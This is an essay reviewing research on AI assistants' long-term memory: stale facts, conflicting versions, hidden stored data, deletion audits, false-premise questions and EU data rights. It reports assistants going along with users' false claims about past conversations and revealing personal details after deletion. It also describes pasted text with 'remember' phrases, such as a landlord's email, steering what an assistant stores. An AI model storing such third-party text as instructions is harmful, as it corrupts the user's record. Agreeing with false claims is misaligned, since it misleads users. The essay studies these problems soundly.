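Zaman and Hoque claim that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. In one of their examples, ChatGPT recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", without indicating when. This would be a serious form of over-inference, but their evidence for it is thin. They print the entries with altered details and without the messages that led to them, so a reader can't tell whether the user had called the cough persistent. They also found that symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the conversations that disclosed health information, but of only 4% of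 the entries that did. This difference could mean that ChatGPT converted symptoms into something more lasting, as they argue, or that it mostly left passing symptoms out.

The classifications are not always consistent either. Of the 7,051 entries, the model used to classify them labelled 2,899 as health disclosures but gave 5,760 the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserve for text that discloses no personal health information. At least 1,608 entries must have received both the label and the lowest score.

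Repeating *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* on Dreaming V3 would be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries. The memory that users can see may also be incomplete, since *FORGETMENOT* (2026) got ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to disclose personal details that did not appear on their memory pages.

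## Facts that were true and have stopped being true

An entry that was correct when it was saved can become outdated. Suppose Ruth moves in June. If the assistant's memory still lists her old address in July, the assistant may recommend a dentist an hour from her new home.

Replacing the old address as soon as the new one arrives prevents that mistake but can cause another. In August, Ruth wants help with a letter to her former landlord, who hasn't returned the deposit on the old flat. An assistant that remembers only the new address can't tell which flat she means and might put the wrong address in the letter.

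### Old entries left in force, and old entries overwritten

A memory system can therefore fail by treating an old fact as current, or by replacing it so completely that the record no longer shows it was ever true. To help with both the dentist and the letter, the assistant needs a record of Ruth's current address and her earlier one, with dates.

*TEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for changing facts, gives the example of a user who has lived in Shanghai, then Chengdu, then Suzhou. If the memory keeps only his latest address, the model can't use it to answer where he lived before Chengdu. Keeping all three addresses makes this possible, but the model still has to pick the right city for each question.

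*CALM* (2026) tested both abilities by asking about the same stored changes twice, once about the present and once about an earlier time. The CALM system keeps old and new records and chooses between them depending on the question. It beat the strongest alternative by 3.71 percentage points on questions about the present and 9.26 on questions about the past, so keeping the old records didn't have to make answers about the present worse. *LEDGER* (2026) similarly keeps the old value after a change and ends the period for which it is recorded as true.

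Overwriting can also destroy something that is still true. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a passing cold. The update worked as designed, but the allergy had been filed in the wrong place. *Ground Truth First* also found that every design that discarded the original episodes after condensing them lost information about the past. OpenAI's revision of "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore" is a small case of overwriting, because the new sentence no longer shows that the trip was once only a plan.

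Researchers have studied entries left in force much more than entries overwritten.

### Changes that nobody announces

In HaluMem, Mem0 made only about a quarter of the updates it should have made. Updating is harder still when the user never says that anything has changed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark entirely from such implicit conflicts. They define one by two conditions. The first is:

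mₙ ⊨ᴋ ¬vₒ(a)

Here a is an attribute of the user, such as where she lives, vₒ(a) is the value that an earlier message supported, mₙ is the new message, and K is ordinary knowledge of the world. The formula means that mₙ and K together imply that the old value no longer holds. The second condition is that nobody has said so explicitly, so a conflict doesn't count if the user has written "I no longer live there" or "actually, I now cycle".

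Some of these conflicts concern a single attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions signing a new lease and setting up utilities in Portland. Both remarks are about where she lives, so a system that compares entries on the same subject has a fair chance of detecting the conflict.

In other conflicts, a change in one part of a user's life affects another. A user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later he says he broke his leg playing basketball. The second message is about his health and doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that still plans his commute around the bicycle makes a bad mistake. To catch the conflict, a system has to work out that a broken leg affects how people travel.

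Some examples are less clear. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user has left Portland. That is likely, but the user could also be on holiday.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each kind, and three questions per scenario. Language models wrote the scenarios from a list of 104 attributes, including pets, debts and bedtimes, and a researcher reviewed every scenario. The old and new statements each appear in a short conversation. Another 48 conversations surround them, bringing the history to about 150,000 tokens. The researchers filtered those 48 so that only the new statement would reveal the change.

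### Recognising a change, resisting an old premise, and acting

For the cyclist with the broken leg, the three questions would run roughly as follows:

- **State resolution** tests whether the system recognises that the old belief is outdated. Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Premise resistance** tests whether it rejects a question that takes the old belief for granted. Since the user cycles to work every day, which new route would you recommend?
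- **Implicit policy adaptation** tests whether it acts on the new state when an ordinary request mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. I have to be at the office tomorrow, so how should I get there?

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with same-attribute conflicts first and spreading conflicts second.

| System | Recognising | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
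| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The first four rows are language models that had the history in their context. GPT-4o mini's context window was too small for the full history, so it received a shortened one that always included both relevant conversations. The last four rows are memory systems, all using GPT-4o mini. CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own prototype.

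Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the plain models. When asked directly, it recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes, but when a question assumed the outdated belief, it resisted that premise in only 30% of the same scenarios. In at least 62% of them, it therefore went along with a belief it had recognised as out of date.

The resistance scores may overstate the problem for a personal assistant, because the benchmark words these questions as if they came from a third person who had missed the news about the user. In ordinary use, the person asking is nearly always the user. If Ruth writes "since I cycle to work", she is a better source than any stored entry, and the assistant should probably believe her. The acting questions are closer to daily use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed them 29% of the time on same-attribute conflicts and 45% on spreading ones.

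STALE also can't detect the opposite error of treating entries as outdated too readily. Every scenario contains a real change, so a system that treated everything it had stored as possibly outdated would get full marks for recognition. Under the grading instructions, an answer is acceptable if it shows awareness that the old information is "possibly" no longer valid.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers, which raises another doubt because the Gemini family also came top among the plain models. This probably matters little. When people graded 240 of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, they agreed with the grader 95.8% of the time and found only two answers that it had wrongly accepted.

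### Why LightMem kept its old entries

Chao and colleagues found that lost information explained only part of the failures of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems. The new evidence was among the 20 entries that LightMem retrieved for 77.5% of the recognition and resistance questions and 67.8% of the acting questions. Even when the model received the new evidence, it failed 56.1% of the recognition questions, 78.6% of the acting questions and 99% of the resistance questions.

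Much of the problem arose earlier, during updating. When new information arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most closely related stored entries. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for updating. If each case involves one old entry, LightMem marked it for updating in about 2% of all cases (0.605 × 0.033 ≈ 0.02). In most of the others, the old and new entries both stayed in the store, with no sign of which was current.

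Retrieval then tended to favour the old entry, because a question about cycling resembles an entry about cycling more than it resembles an entry about a broken leg. On the recognition questions, the old evidence ranked first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence 5.2%.

In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, LightMem's model correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, it gave Seattle advice. For that question, the old Seattle entry had ranked first and the best entry about Austin tenth.

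Plain models given the whole history may do something similar. Chao and colleagues examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes a later one. It linked the question to both the old and the new conversations, but showed little connection between the two conversations. This suggests that the models resolved the conflict only when a question required it, if at all. Attention is weak evidence about how a model reasons, though, and the researchers present this as a diagnosis, not as proof of a cause.

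### How CUPMEM retires an entry

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to decide what is current when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the broken leg, it would work like this:

1. **Extract.** A model picks out statements that bear on the user's present state and files each one in a fixed scheme of ten areas of life, divided into smaller slots. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
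2. **Update the same slot.** The system adds the new value, uses it to refine or replace an existing one, or does nothing. This deals with entries on the same subject.
3. **Search further.** A model predicts which other areas the change might affect. An injury might affect routine and transport, so the system collects the entries stored there, including the one about cycling. It also makes a small search of everything else, in case the prediction missed something.
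4. **Judge.** A model considers each old entry it has found and decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it stale or mark the matter as unknown. "Unknown" is for cases where the old value is no longer safe to assume but nothing reliable has taken its place.
5. **Answer.** When a question arrives, the system works out what the question takes for granted and checks that against these decisions. Only active entries can serve as facts about the present.

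CUPMEM also avoids overwriting stale entries by keeping them in an archive. But all the benchmark's questions are about the present, so the results don't show how well CUPMEM would answer questions about the past.

With the same language model, these steps raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from recognising changes and resisting old premises. On acting, CUPMEM scored only 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for spreading conflicts, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with only the plain history. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the automatic grader rejected about one in six of the acting answers that people accepted.

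The model that wrote the replies may be part of the reason. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMEM with the much larger Qwen3.5-122B on 60 episodes built from the spreading conflicts, and it scored 80.56% overall and 75% on acting. They recast each scenario as an agent returning to a team whose plans had changed, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. CUPMEM used nearly two million tokens per episode, about four times as many as the system they proposed, also called TRACE.

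CUPMEM depends on its fixed scheme and could easily mishandle a fact that fits none of its slots. Each scenario also contains just one change, but over a year Ruth's address, job and commute might all change, some of them twice, and a mistake about one could lead the system to retire the wrong entries about the others.

### When the model has both versions

If a memory system never removes or flags outdated facts, the model that writes the reply has to choose between the old and new versions. Several groups have studied this choice with FactConsolidation, a test in MemoryAgentBench. The test gives the model a numbered list of statements, some of which contradict earlier ones, and tells it to treat the higher-numbered statement as the newer fact. Answering a question can take one statement or several linked together.

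This should be much easier than STALE, since the contradictions are explicit and the model has the rule. But *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) reports that the best memory or retrieval system in the benchmark's own comparison correctly answered only 54% of the single-statement questions on the longest list. Mem0 answered 18% and Zep 7%. None of the 22 systems got more than 7% of the chained questions right.

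In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing a model the old version of a fact alongside the new one. They took 74 questions about facts that had changed and gave the model exactly four statements for each. Both conditions included the newest version of the fact, which contained the correct answer. In one condition, the other three statements were unrelated. In the other, the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements. The prompt and the amount of text stayed the same.

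Both models tested answered every question correctly without the obsolete statement, but when it was included, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Together the models gave 50 wrong answers, and all 50 were the obsolete value.

On a list of 455 statements, increasing the retrieved evidence from about 4 statements to about 34 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the evidence always included the newest version. On questions about facts that had changed, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%.

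The old values in this test often match ordinary knowledge, which makes the result harder to interpret. One list first attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to its real author, Pierre Beaumarchais, and later to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be drawing on its training as well as on the obsolete statement. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore claim only that old values like these can mislead models, not that being out of date explains the whole effect.

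No model learned in training where Ruth lives, so it might be less likely to give an old address. General assumptions, such as that a user's brother is alive, could still have some effect. The two models are also small and come from the same family.

One possible remedy is to avoid having the language model choose which statement is current. In a paper originally titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram have a model list every retrieved statement that matches the question, then use ordinary code to pick the one with the highest number. This raised average accuracy on single-statement questions across four lists from 67.2% to 78.0%.

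A further comparison doesn't support the original title. When a language model, rather than code, picked from the same kind of list, accuracy was 76.0%, and the two did equally well on the longest list. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model list the candidates before answering. A model can usually pick the newest value from a clean, dated list. The method also gave no advantage on 45 questions about changed facts in LongMemEval, which uses simulated chats. It got 26 right, while answering directly got 29.

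FactConsolidation has its own weakness. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that uses no language model and always treats the newest statement as true. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions. For another 67, the official answer depends on a statement that the list had replaced. For example, one list changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the official answer still depends on New Delhi being the capital.

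Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% overall, with 84.7% on the questions the program solved and 10.4% on the 67 it did not. In some cases where Gemini appeared not to use the newest fact, it had therefore probably followed the instructions, and the answer key was inconsistent with them.

Such a simple rule seldom works for personal memory, because a program first has to know that two entries concern the same fact. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the memory stores that contained a conflict. The newest statement also isn't always the one to follow, as the allergy and the cold show. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes scenarios in which an earlier decision still stands, but a system that updates too readily would drop it.

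### Later models on the same problem

Stronger models have helped, but unevenly. Xiong and colleagues tested three models on the spreading conflicts from STALE, using several fairly simple ways of handling memory with each. Each model's best score was 30.0% for Qwen3.5-122B, 26.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 70.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. TRACE, which checks each saved item against later events before letting an agent use it, raised these scores to 52.3%, 54.4% and 88.8%.

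Another test compared TRACE with two simple policies. Starting from an empty memory removed all the stale information but kept none of the valid information, while restoring everything brought the stale information back. TRACE kept between 92.6% and 98.3% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the rest. It had no consistent advantage on a test where the replacements were explicit, which suggests that the extra checking is worthwhile mainly when changes aren't stated.

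Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios, giving it only short extracts from the history. It scored 39.5%, but the extracts contained both the old and the new statements in just 58% of scenarios, so the score doesn't show that it is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working from extracts is probably closer to how assistants use memory than rereading 150,000 tokens for every reply.

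The paper's main contribution is to explain why it is so hard to check whether an assistant has acted on a change. GPT-5.5, acting as a second model that checked draft replies for outdated assumptions, caught 88% of them in recognition answers and all of them in resistance answers, both of which respond to direct questions, but 38% in replies to open-ended requests. A list of weekend ideas can assume the user still lives in Seattle without saying so, which leaves no false statement for the checker to find.

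Sun and He therefore work in the other direction. Their system lists what has changed about the user, checks whether the draft reply still makes sense given each change, and rewrites it if it doesn't. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score to 73.6%.

It also made the assistant more tiresome. When nothing had changed, the system still rewrote 80% of the replies, mostly by adding a question to confirm a detail with the user. Different models judged between 56% and 94% of these additions unnecessary. A version that corrected only established errors rewrote 3% of replies when nothing had changed and still scored 72.3%, so most of the questions added very little to accuracy.

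Stronger models than these are now available, and they may do better. But results from Fan and colleagues suggest that better retrieval alone won't eliminate the problem. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the relevant evidence for 306 questions, and it failed 36. Automatic judges attributed 16 of those failures to the model using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Fan and colleagues treat 16 as an upper limit because human reviewers attributed fewer failures to this cause.

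### The brother's flat

Ruth's remark in May about her brother's flat looks like a spreading conflict, because it concerns property but bears on the March entry about his health. A system like LightMem might well find that entry, since both mention him, but detect no contradiction between them. If so, it would keep "User has a brother who is ill" as a current fact, and in July the assistant might suggest a good book for his hospital stay.

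But the case of Ruth's brother doesn't meet Chao and colleagues' definition. The remark about sorting through a flat makes it doubtful that he is still ill, or still alive, without implying that he has recovered or died. The benchmark's reviewers rejected scenarios in which the new statement was too weak to overturn the old one, so it leaves out remarks like this. That was sensible for a test that needs clear answers, but a high score wouldn't show that a system could handle this case, where it has to stop relying on the old entry without deciding what has replaced it.

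CUPMEM's "unknown" marking suits this situation. If someone asked whether Ruth's brother was still ill, the assistant could answer that he was ill in March and that his current condition is unknown. If Ruth asked for ideas for a family lunch, the assistant wouldn't assume that he would be ill or absent.

*MoM* (2026) supports leaving a question like this open, though it tested a much simpler problem. In each of 140 trials, two reports gave different locations for the same object, and nothing showed which was right until a later check. A system that kept both reports and marked them as disputed gave the correct location after the check 97.9% of the time. Graphiti, which usually resolved the conflict as soon as the second report arrived, did so 39.3% of the time. A store that always keeps the latest report would record one location as certain and be right only by chance.

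Overwriting would do more harm in Ruth's case than in the case of a misplaced object. Suppose the system replaces the March entry with "User's brother has died", and in September she mentions that he has burnt the toast again. The assistant could work out that he is alive, but it would have lost the record of his illness. It might then treat a remark about his next scan as new bad news and ask her to explain what she had already told it.

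When the assistant marks the illness as no longer current, it should keep her request about mentioning him, because a change in his health doesn't cancel it. A step like CUPMEM's wider search, which looks for other entries that a change might affect, could easily retire the request along with the facts around it.

The request also limits when the assistant can find out what happened. If it doesn't ask in May and she doesn't mention him again, it has to leave the entry marked unknown, possibly for months.

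## How a user can check, correct and delete the record

Ruth can look at what the assistant has stored about her brother and correct it herself, without waiting for him to come up again. But different ways of checking show different stores, so a fact missing from one may still reach the model from another.

### Four ways to look

The memory page shows what a model has written about a user. In Claude this is a list of topics, and in ChatGPT it is a summary or the older list of saved memories. She can easily spot false entries about her own life, since she knows where she lives and whether her brother has died. Omissions, such as a condition left out of an entry, are harder to catch because she will notice one only if she remembers what she said. OpenAI also warns that its page doesn't show everything ChatGPT can use.

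When a user asks "What do you remember about me?", the model writes an answer that may omit stored entries, either because retrieval didn't supply them or because the model left them out. If the assistant can also search old chats, its answer may mix stored entries with text from transcripts. Claude shows each search, and Anthropic says Claude adds citations that link to the original chats.

Old chats are transcripts, so a user can compare an entry with what she said. Claude can search them for users on paid plans, but a search outside a project doesn't reach chats inside one, and no search reaches incognito or deleted chats. Reading the chat is safer than asking the assistant what it contains. In Chen and colleagues' test of proposals that users had ignored, four models given the full history acted correctly on both the accepted and the ignored version of a proposal in only 3% to 14% of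 pairs.

A data export can contain transcripts, memory entries or both. Anthropic includes all memory data in Claude's exports. ChatGPT's export apparently no longer includes memory entries, as Zaman and Hoque noted, so Ruth's would contain her March conversation but not the entry a model wrote about it. An export also copies the memory store as it is on one day, so it may not include earlier versions of entries the system has revised.

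### What the memory page leaves out

*FORGETMENOT* measured the gap between what users can see and what the products can reveal. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two users and gave each 83 personal attributes, from birthplace and diet to net worth and drug use. Where they could, they chose rare values, such as an illness uncommon at the user's age, to make lucky guesses less likely.

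Each invented user had about 13 ordinary conversations, on tasks such as writing emails, in which the attributes came up without any request to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the stored memory. They read the memory page, asked the product in general terms what it remembered, and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods revealed it at least once. The table gives their percentages as numbers of attributes out of 83.

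| Product | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

On average, the memory page showed 21 percentage points fewer of the 83 attributes than specific questions revealed. The researchers describe this as about 20% less, which understates the gap. The five pages showed a total of 86 attributes, about half the 174 that specific questions revealed. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed nothing, while Claude's showed as many attributes as the questions revealed.

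A user who asks once will usually learn less than the table suggests. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the attributes at least once in reply to specific questions, but only 35% of its individual replies gave the right value. A single "I don't have that" is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has nothing stored. In one case, Copilot answered a direct question by saying it had no birth date for the user, then gave the date when prompted in a different way. Requesting a task that needed the attribute sometimes worked better. Such requests recovered health details 14% of the time, compared with 10% for direct questions.

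The researchers conclude that the products keep an internal memory that users can't see. That is likely, and it fits OpenAI's warning about its page. But the products still revealed some attributes after the researchers had deleted everything they could, so some of the gap could come from deleted chats that a product had not finished removing.

### When pasted text contains "remember"

Emails and notes often contain phrases such as "remember" or "save this", addressed to someone else or to no one. To test their effect, the researchers gave the product text that combined such phrases with the user's attributes, then asked it to do an ordinary task, such as summarising the text. They compared how many attributes it stored with how many it stored from the ordinary conversations.

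The number of attributes rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot, 26 to 39 for Claude, 28 to 37 for Gemini and 67 to 70 for ChatGPT, but fell from 49 to 39 for Replika. Claude stored no identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from the ordinary conversations, but stored half of them from the pasted text.

The word "remember" may not explain all of this. The pasted text put many attributes into one block, while the ordinary conversations spread them over 10 to 14 turns, some with typing errors. In a smaller trial with 12 attributes, most products stored more from pasted text than from conversations in which the user asked them to remember each attribute. If the word were the whole cause, the products should have stored at least as much from those conversations.

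The pasted text was always about the account holder, so the audit doesn't show what happens to other people's claims. If Ruth's landlord writes, "Remember that you agreed to the larger deposit," and she pastes in his email for help with a reply, an assistant could take his sentence as an instruction to store something she disputes.

### Correcting and deleting

A user can edit or delete a topic in Claude's memory, or tell Claude in a chat what to change, and the change applies from their next conversation. Pausing memory keeps the existing entries, while resetting it deletes them all, including those for projects. Turning off saved memories in ChatGPT does not delete them. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information.

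The second step can delete more than a user intends. Ruth talked about her brother and her lease in the same March conversation, so if she deletes it to remove his illness, she also loses the only full text of her request about the deposit and the assistant's agreement. Telling the assistant to forget something puts the fact she wanted to remove into a new chat. A correction may not last, because a background process that goes back to the old chats could draw the same wrong conclusion again unless it also takes her correction into account.

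To test complete deletion in *FORGETMENOT*, the researchers deleted the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours, and repeated their questions. The table shows the percentage of specific questions that still got the right value, alongside the earlier results. Replika's earlier figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Product | Ordinary chats: memory kept | Ordinary chats: memory deleted | Pasted text: memory kept | Pasted text: memory deleted |
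|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 |

Deletion worked best in Claude and Gemini, though neither result was perfect. After deletion, Gemini scored zero on direct questions, but 2.9% of its replies to more forceful or indirect prompts still contained a correct value. ChatGPT's score after ordinary chats fell by only about a quarter.

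Some of these figures are hard to explain. Deletion made almost no difference to Copilot after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text, and the researchers give no reason. The option to delete all memories was unavailable for Gemini, so they apparently repeated the chat deletion procedure. Its score still fell from 10.3% to zero, which suggests some material may disappear with time.

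The audit also doesn't describe a control account that had never received the attributes, so it is hard to say how many correct answers were guesses. ChatGPT's replies after deletion included ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa, which are unlikely guesses, but also relationship status and alcohol use, which are easier to guess. The researchers labelled wrong values separately but don't report how common they were, which would have helped show how many answers were guesses.

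The study used only two invented users, so a fault in one account could change a product's figures a good deal. The products also changed during the study. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system partway through, so the results for Claude may combine two designs. The researchers used fairly basic prompts, and stronger ones might have revealed more.

Deleting a memory also can't retrieve copies that have already left the product. In a separate trial, Gemini sent emails on the user's behalf that revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, although none of those values appeared in the current conversation.

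### Conversations that never took place

Checking is harder when the user's own memory is wrong. Suppose Ruth writes in July, "You promised to ring my landlord," when the assistant made no such promise. If it has nothing about the landlord, it should say that it has no record of a promise. If it recorded that she decided to ring him herself, it should tell her that.

*MemTrace* tests both situations with the simulated users from HaluMem. When a question concerned something the user had never mentioned, all 13 set-ups answered acceptably at least 89% of the time, and Mem0 reached 99.3%. Some did much worse on questions with a false premise. Mem0 corrected the premise in only 14.6% of these questions and declined to answer 82.5%. Qwen3.5-35B, with the whole history in its context, corrected 88.6% but gave more false answers about things the user had never mentioned.

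Declining to answer is better than agreeing with a false claim. But an assistant that declines when its record contradicts a claim is responding as if it had no record. It could tell Ruth that it "doesn't know" even though an entry in its context would settle the matter.

*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) describes another difficult case, in which several conversations touch on a topic but never give the detail the user asks about. An assistant with three entries about Ruth's lease could build a plausible answer about a phone call even if none of them mentions one.

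These tests mostly ask about facts. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested claims about shared conversations more directly, with 200 questions such as "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" The user had never said this. A reply scored 100 if it fully resisted the claim and 0 if it went along with it. GPT-4o mini averaged 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it.

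Hu and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers found the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the reply without it. That selection lowers the scores for memory systems and widens the gap. The models are also old by now, and none of the memory systems is the one in ChatGPT or Claude. The results therefore don't show that assistants accept most false claims about the past, or that memory does this much harm.

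*MemTrace* and *OP-Bench* both tested Mem0 with GPT-4o mini. That combination gave a false answer to only 2.7% of the questions with false premises in *MemTrace*, but averaged 22 out of 100 in *OP-Bench*. The selection of questions probably explains part of the difference, but the wording may matter too, because a user who says "remember when I told you" invites agreement, unlike one who asks a plain question about a fact.

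*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found chat logs in which real users assumed that the model could recall earlier sessions. One asked, "do you remember our last convo?", and the model replied that it could not. Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model offered to continue that conversation, apparently without access to it.

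An invented answer about someone's own past is unusually hard to check. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for people who need help remembering, notes that nobody can look up what was said in a user's kitchen, and that the user relies on the system because her memory is weak. It therefore treats a fluent invention as "a corrupted memory", not just a poor answer. Ruth, by contrast, can check such an answer as long as she keeps her old chats, because the March transcript would show no promise to ring anyone.

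If the assistant agrees with her instead, the July transcript will contain both her claim and the assistant's agreement, and a model extracting entries from it could store the mistake as "Assistant promised to ring user's landlord." A later search for the promise would then find a conversation that seems to confirm it.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, people's rights over these records go beyond the controls that a company chooses to offer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes an assistant's notes about an account holder. Four of its rules matter most here:

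- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for.
- Article 15 entitles people to know whether a company is processing data about them and to get a copy. It also entitles them to know the purpose and, if the data came from someone else, whatever the company knows about the source.
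- Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.
- Article 17 entitles them to have data erased on certain grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data. There are exceptions, such as data that the company needs for a legal claim.

The right of access covers more than what a memory page shows. If *FORGETMENOT* is right about internal memory, a formal request could reveal entries that Ruth can't see in her settings. But the company normally has a month to reply, and a background process may have changed the entries by then.

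It is less obvious how accuracy applies to a model's guesses. The leading case is Nowak, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 under the law that preceded the GDPR. Peter Nowak had failed an accountancy exam and asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because personal data include opinions and assessments about someone. By the same reasoning, "User prefers low-salt food" is personal data even if the user never said it.

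The court also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is not an inaccuracy, and the candidate can't use the right of rectification to improve it afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if another candidate's answers were attributed to him by mistake, or if the comments did not properly record what the examiner thought. The data would be incomplete if some of his pages were lost.

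These examples fit assistant memory quite well. An entry that attributes the assistant's suggestion or a brother's illness to the user resembles a mixed-up script, and a request recorded without its condition resembles a script with a page missing. Purpose matters here too, since Ruth's old address is inaccurate if the company uses it as her current one, but not in a dated history. A court might well treat a guess about her diet differently if the entry presents it as a guess, but Nowak doesn't settle that.

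The best-known complaints about AI and accuracy concern what a model generates when someone asks about a person, not the notes an assistant stores from that person's own chats. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. In 2025, it complained that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children.

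*FORGETMENOT* quotes draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that correcting or erasing data in a trained model may require retraining the model or even deleting it. But most assistants store memory entries as text outside the model, so the company can change them without retraining. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that correcting an entry is technically impossible, though it may still have to find every copy of the entry and every summary made from it.

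The researchers urge regulators to apply the existing rights of access and deletion to long-term memory, which suggests regulators have not yet addressed it clearly. They also propose a practical test of deletion, which an assistant passes if it can no longer retrieve the information or use it in replies or other actions.

### Editing what both parties did

The controls and the legal rights are designed for data about the user, who is the best person to correct most entries. But some entries describe what the user and the assistant did together. Suppose the memory of a user named Ruth contains "Assistant agreed to remind user about her deposit if she sent the signing date." If Ruth deletes the last six words, the assistant will treat the promise as unconditional from her next conversation. She may do this in good faith, because she has forgotten the condition.

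The March transcript would still contain the condition if she has kept the chat, but someone would have to think to check it. The change itself may not be logged. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not members' edits to their own entries.

Adding to such an entry would be a safer way to correct it, much as Article 16 allows for incomplete data. The original line would stay, followed by "In August, user said she had not agreed to send the date." The assistant would then have both versions and a reason to check the March transcript before relying on either.

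## Memory designs that keep the original words and dates

An assistant can check the March transcript only if something in its memory points to it. In most of the designs described so far, the entries and transcripts are stored separately, with no links between them. Other designs keep the user's words, the dates, or both, and developers can combine these designs.

### Searching the transcripts

The simplest design writes no notes and searches the old chats when a new message arrives, as Claude's first memory feature did when it decided to look. A typical version works like this:

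1. Software cuts each transcript into pieces, often one message from the user plus the assistant's reply.
2. A small model converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The software converts the user's new message in the same way and finds the pieces closest to it.
4. The model that writes the reply receives those pieces in their original wording.

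In June, Ruth writes, "I'm signing the lease this afternoon." The search probably finds the March exchange in which she asked for a reminder before signing, so the model receives her request, its condition and the assistant's agreement.

A lot depends on how the software cuts the text. If it keeps only the user's messages, the agreement is missing. A cut in the middle of her other request could put "don't mention my brother" in one piece and "unless I do" in the next. Developers often let neighbouring pieces overlap to make this less likely.

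### Entries that point back to the conversation

Another design keeps short entries but labels each one with the location of the turn it came from. The entry "User wants a reminder about her deposit" might carry the label "3 March, turn 14". When a search finds the entry in June, the software uses the label to retrieve the original exchange, and the model reads it.

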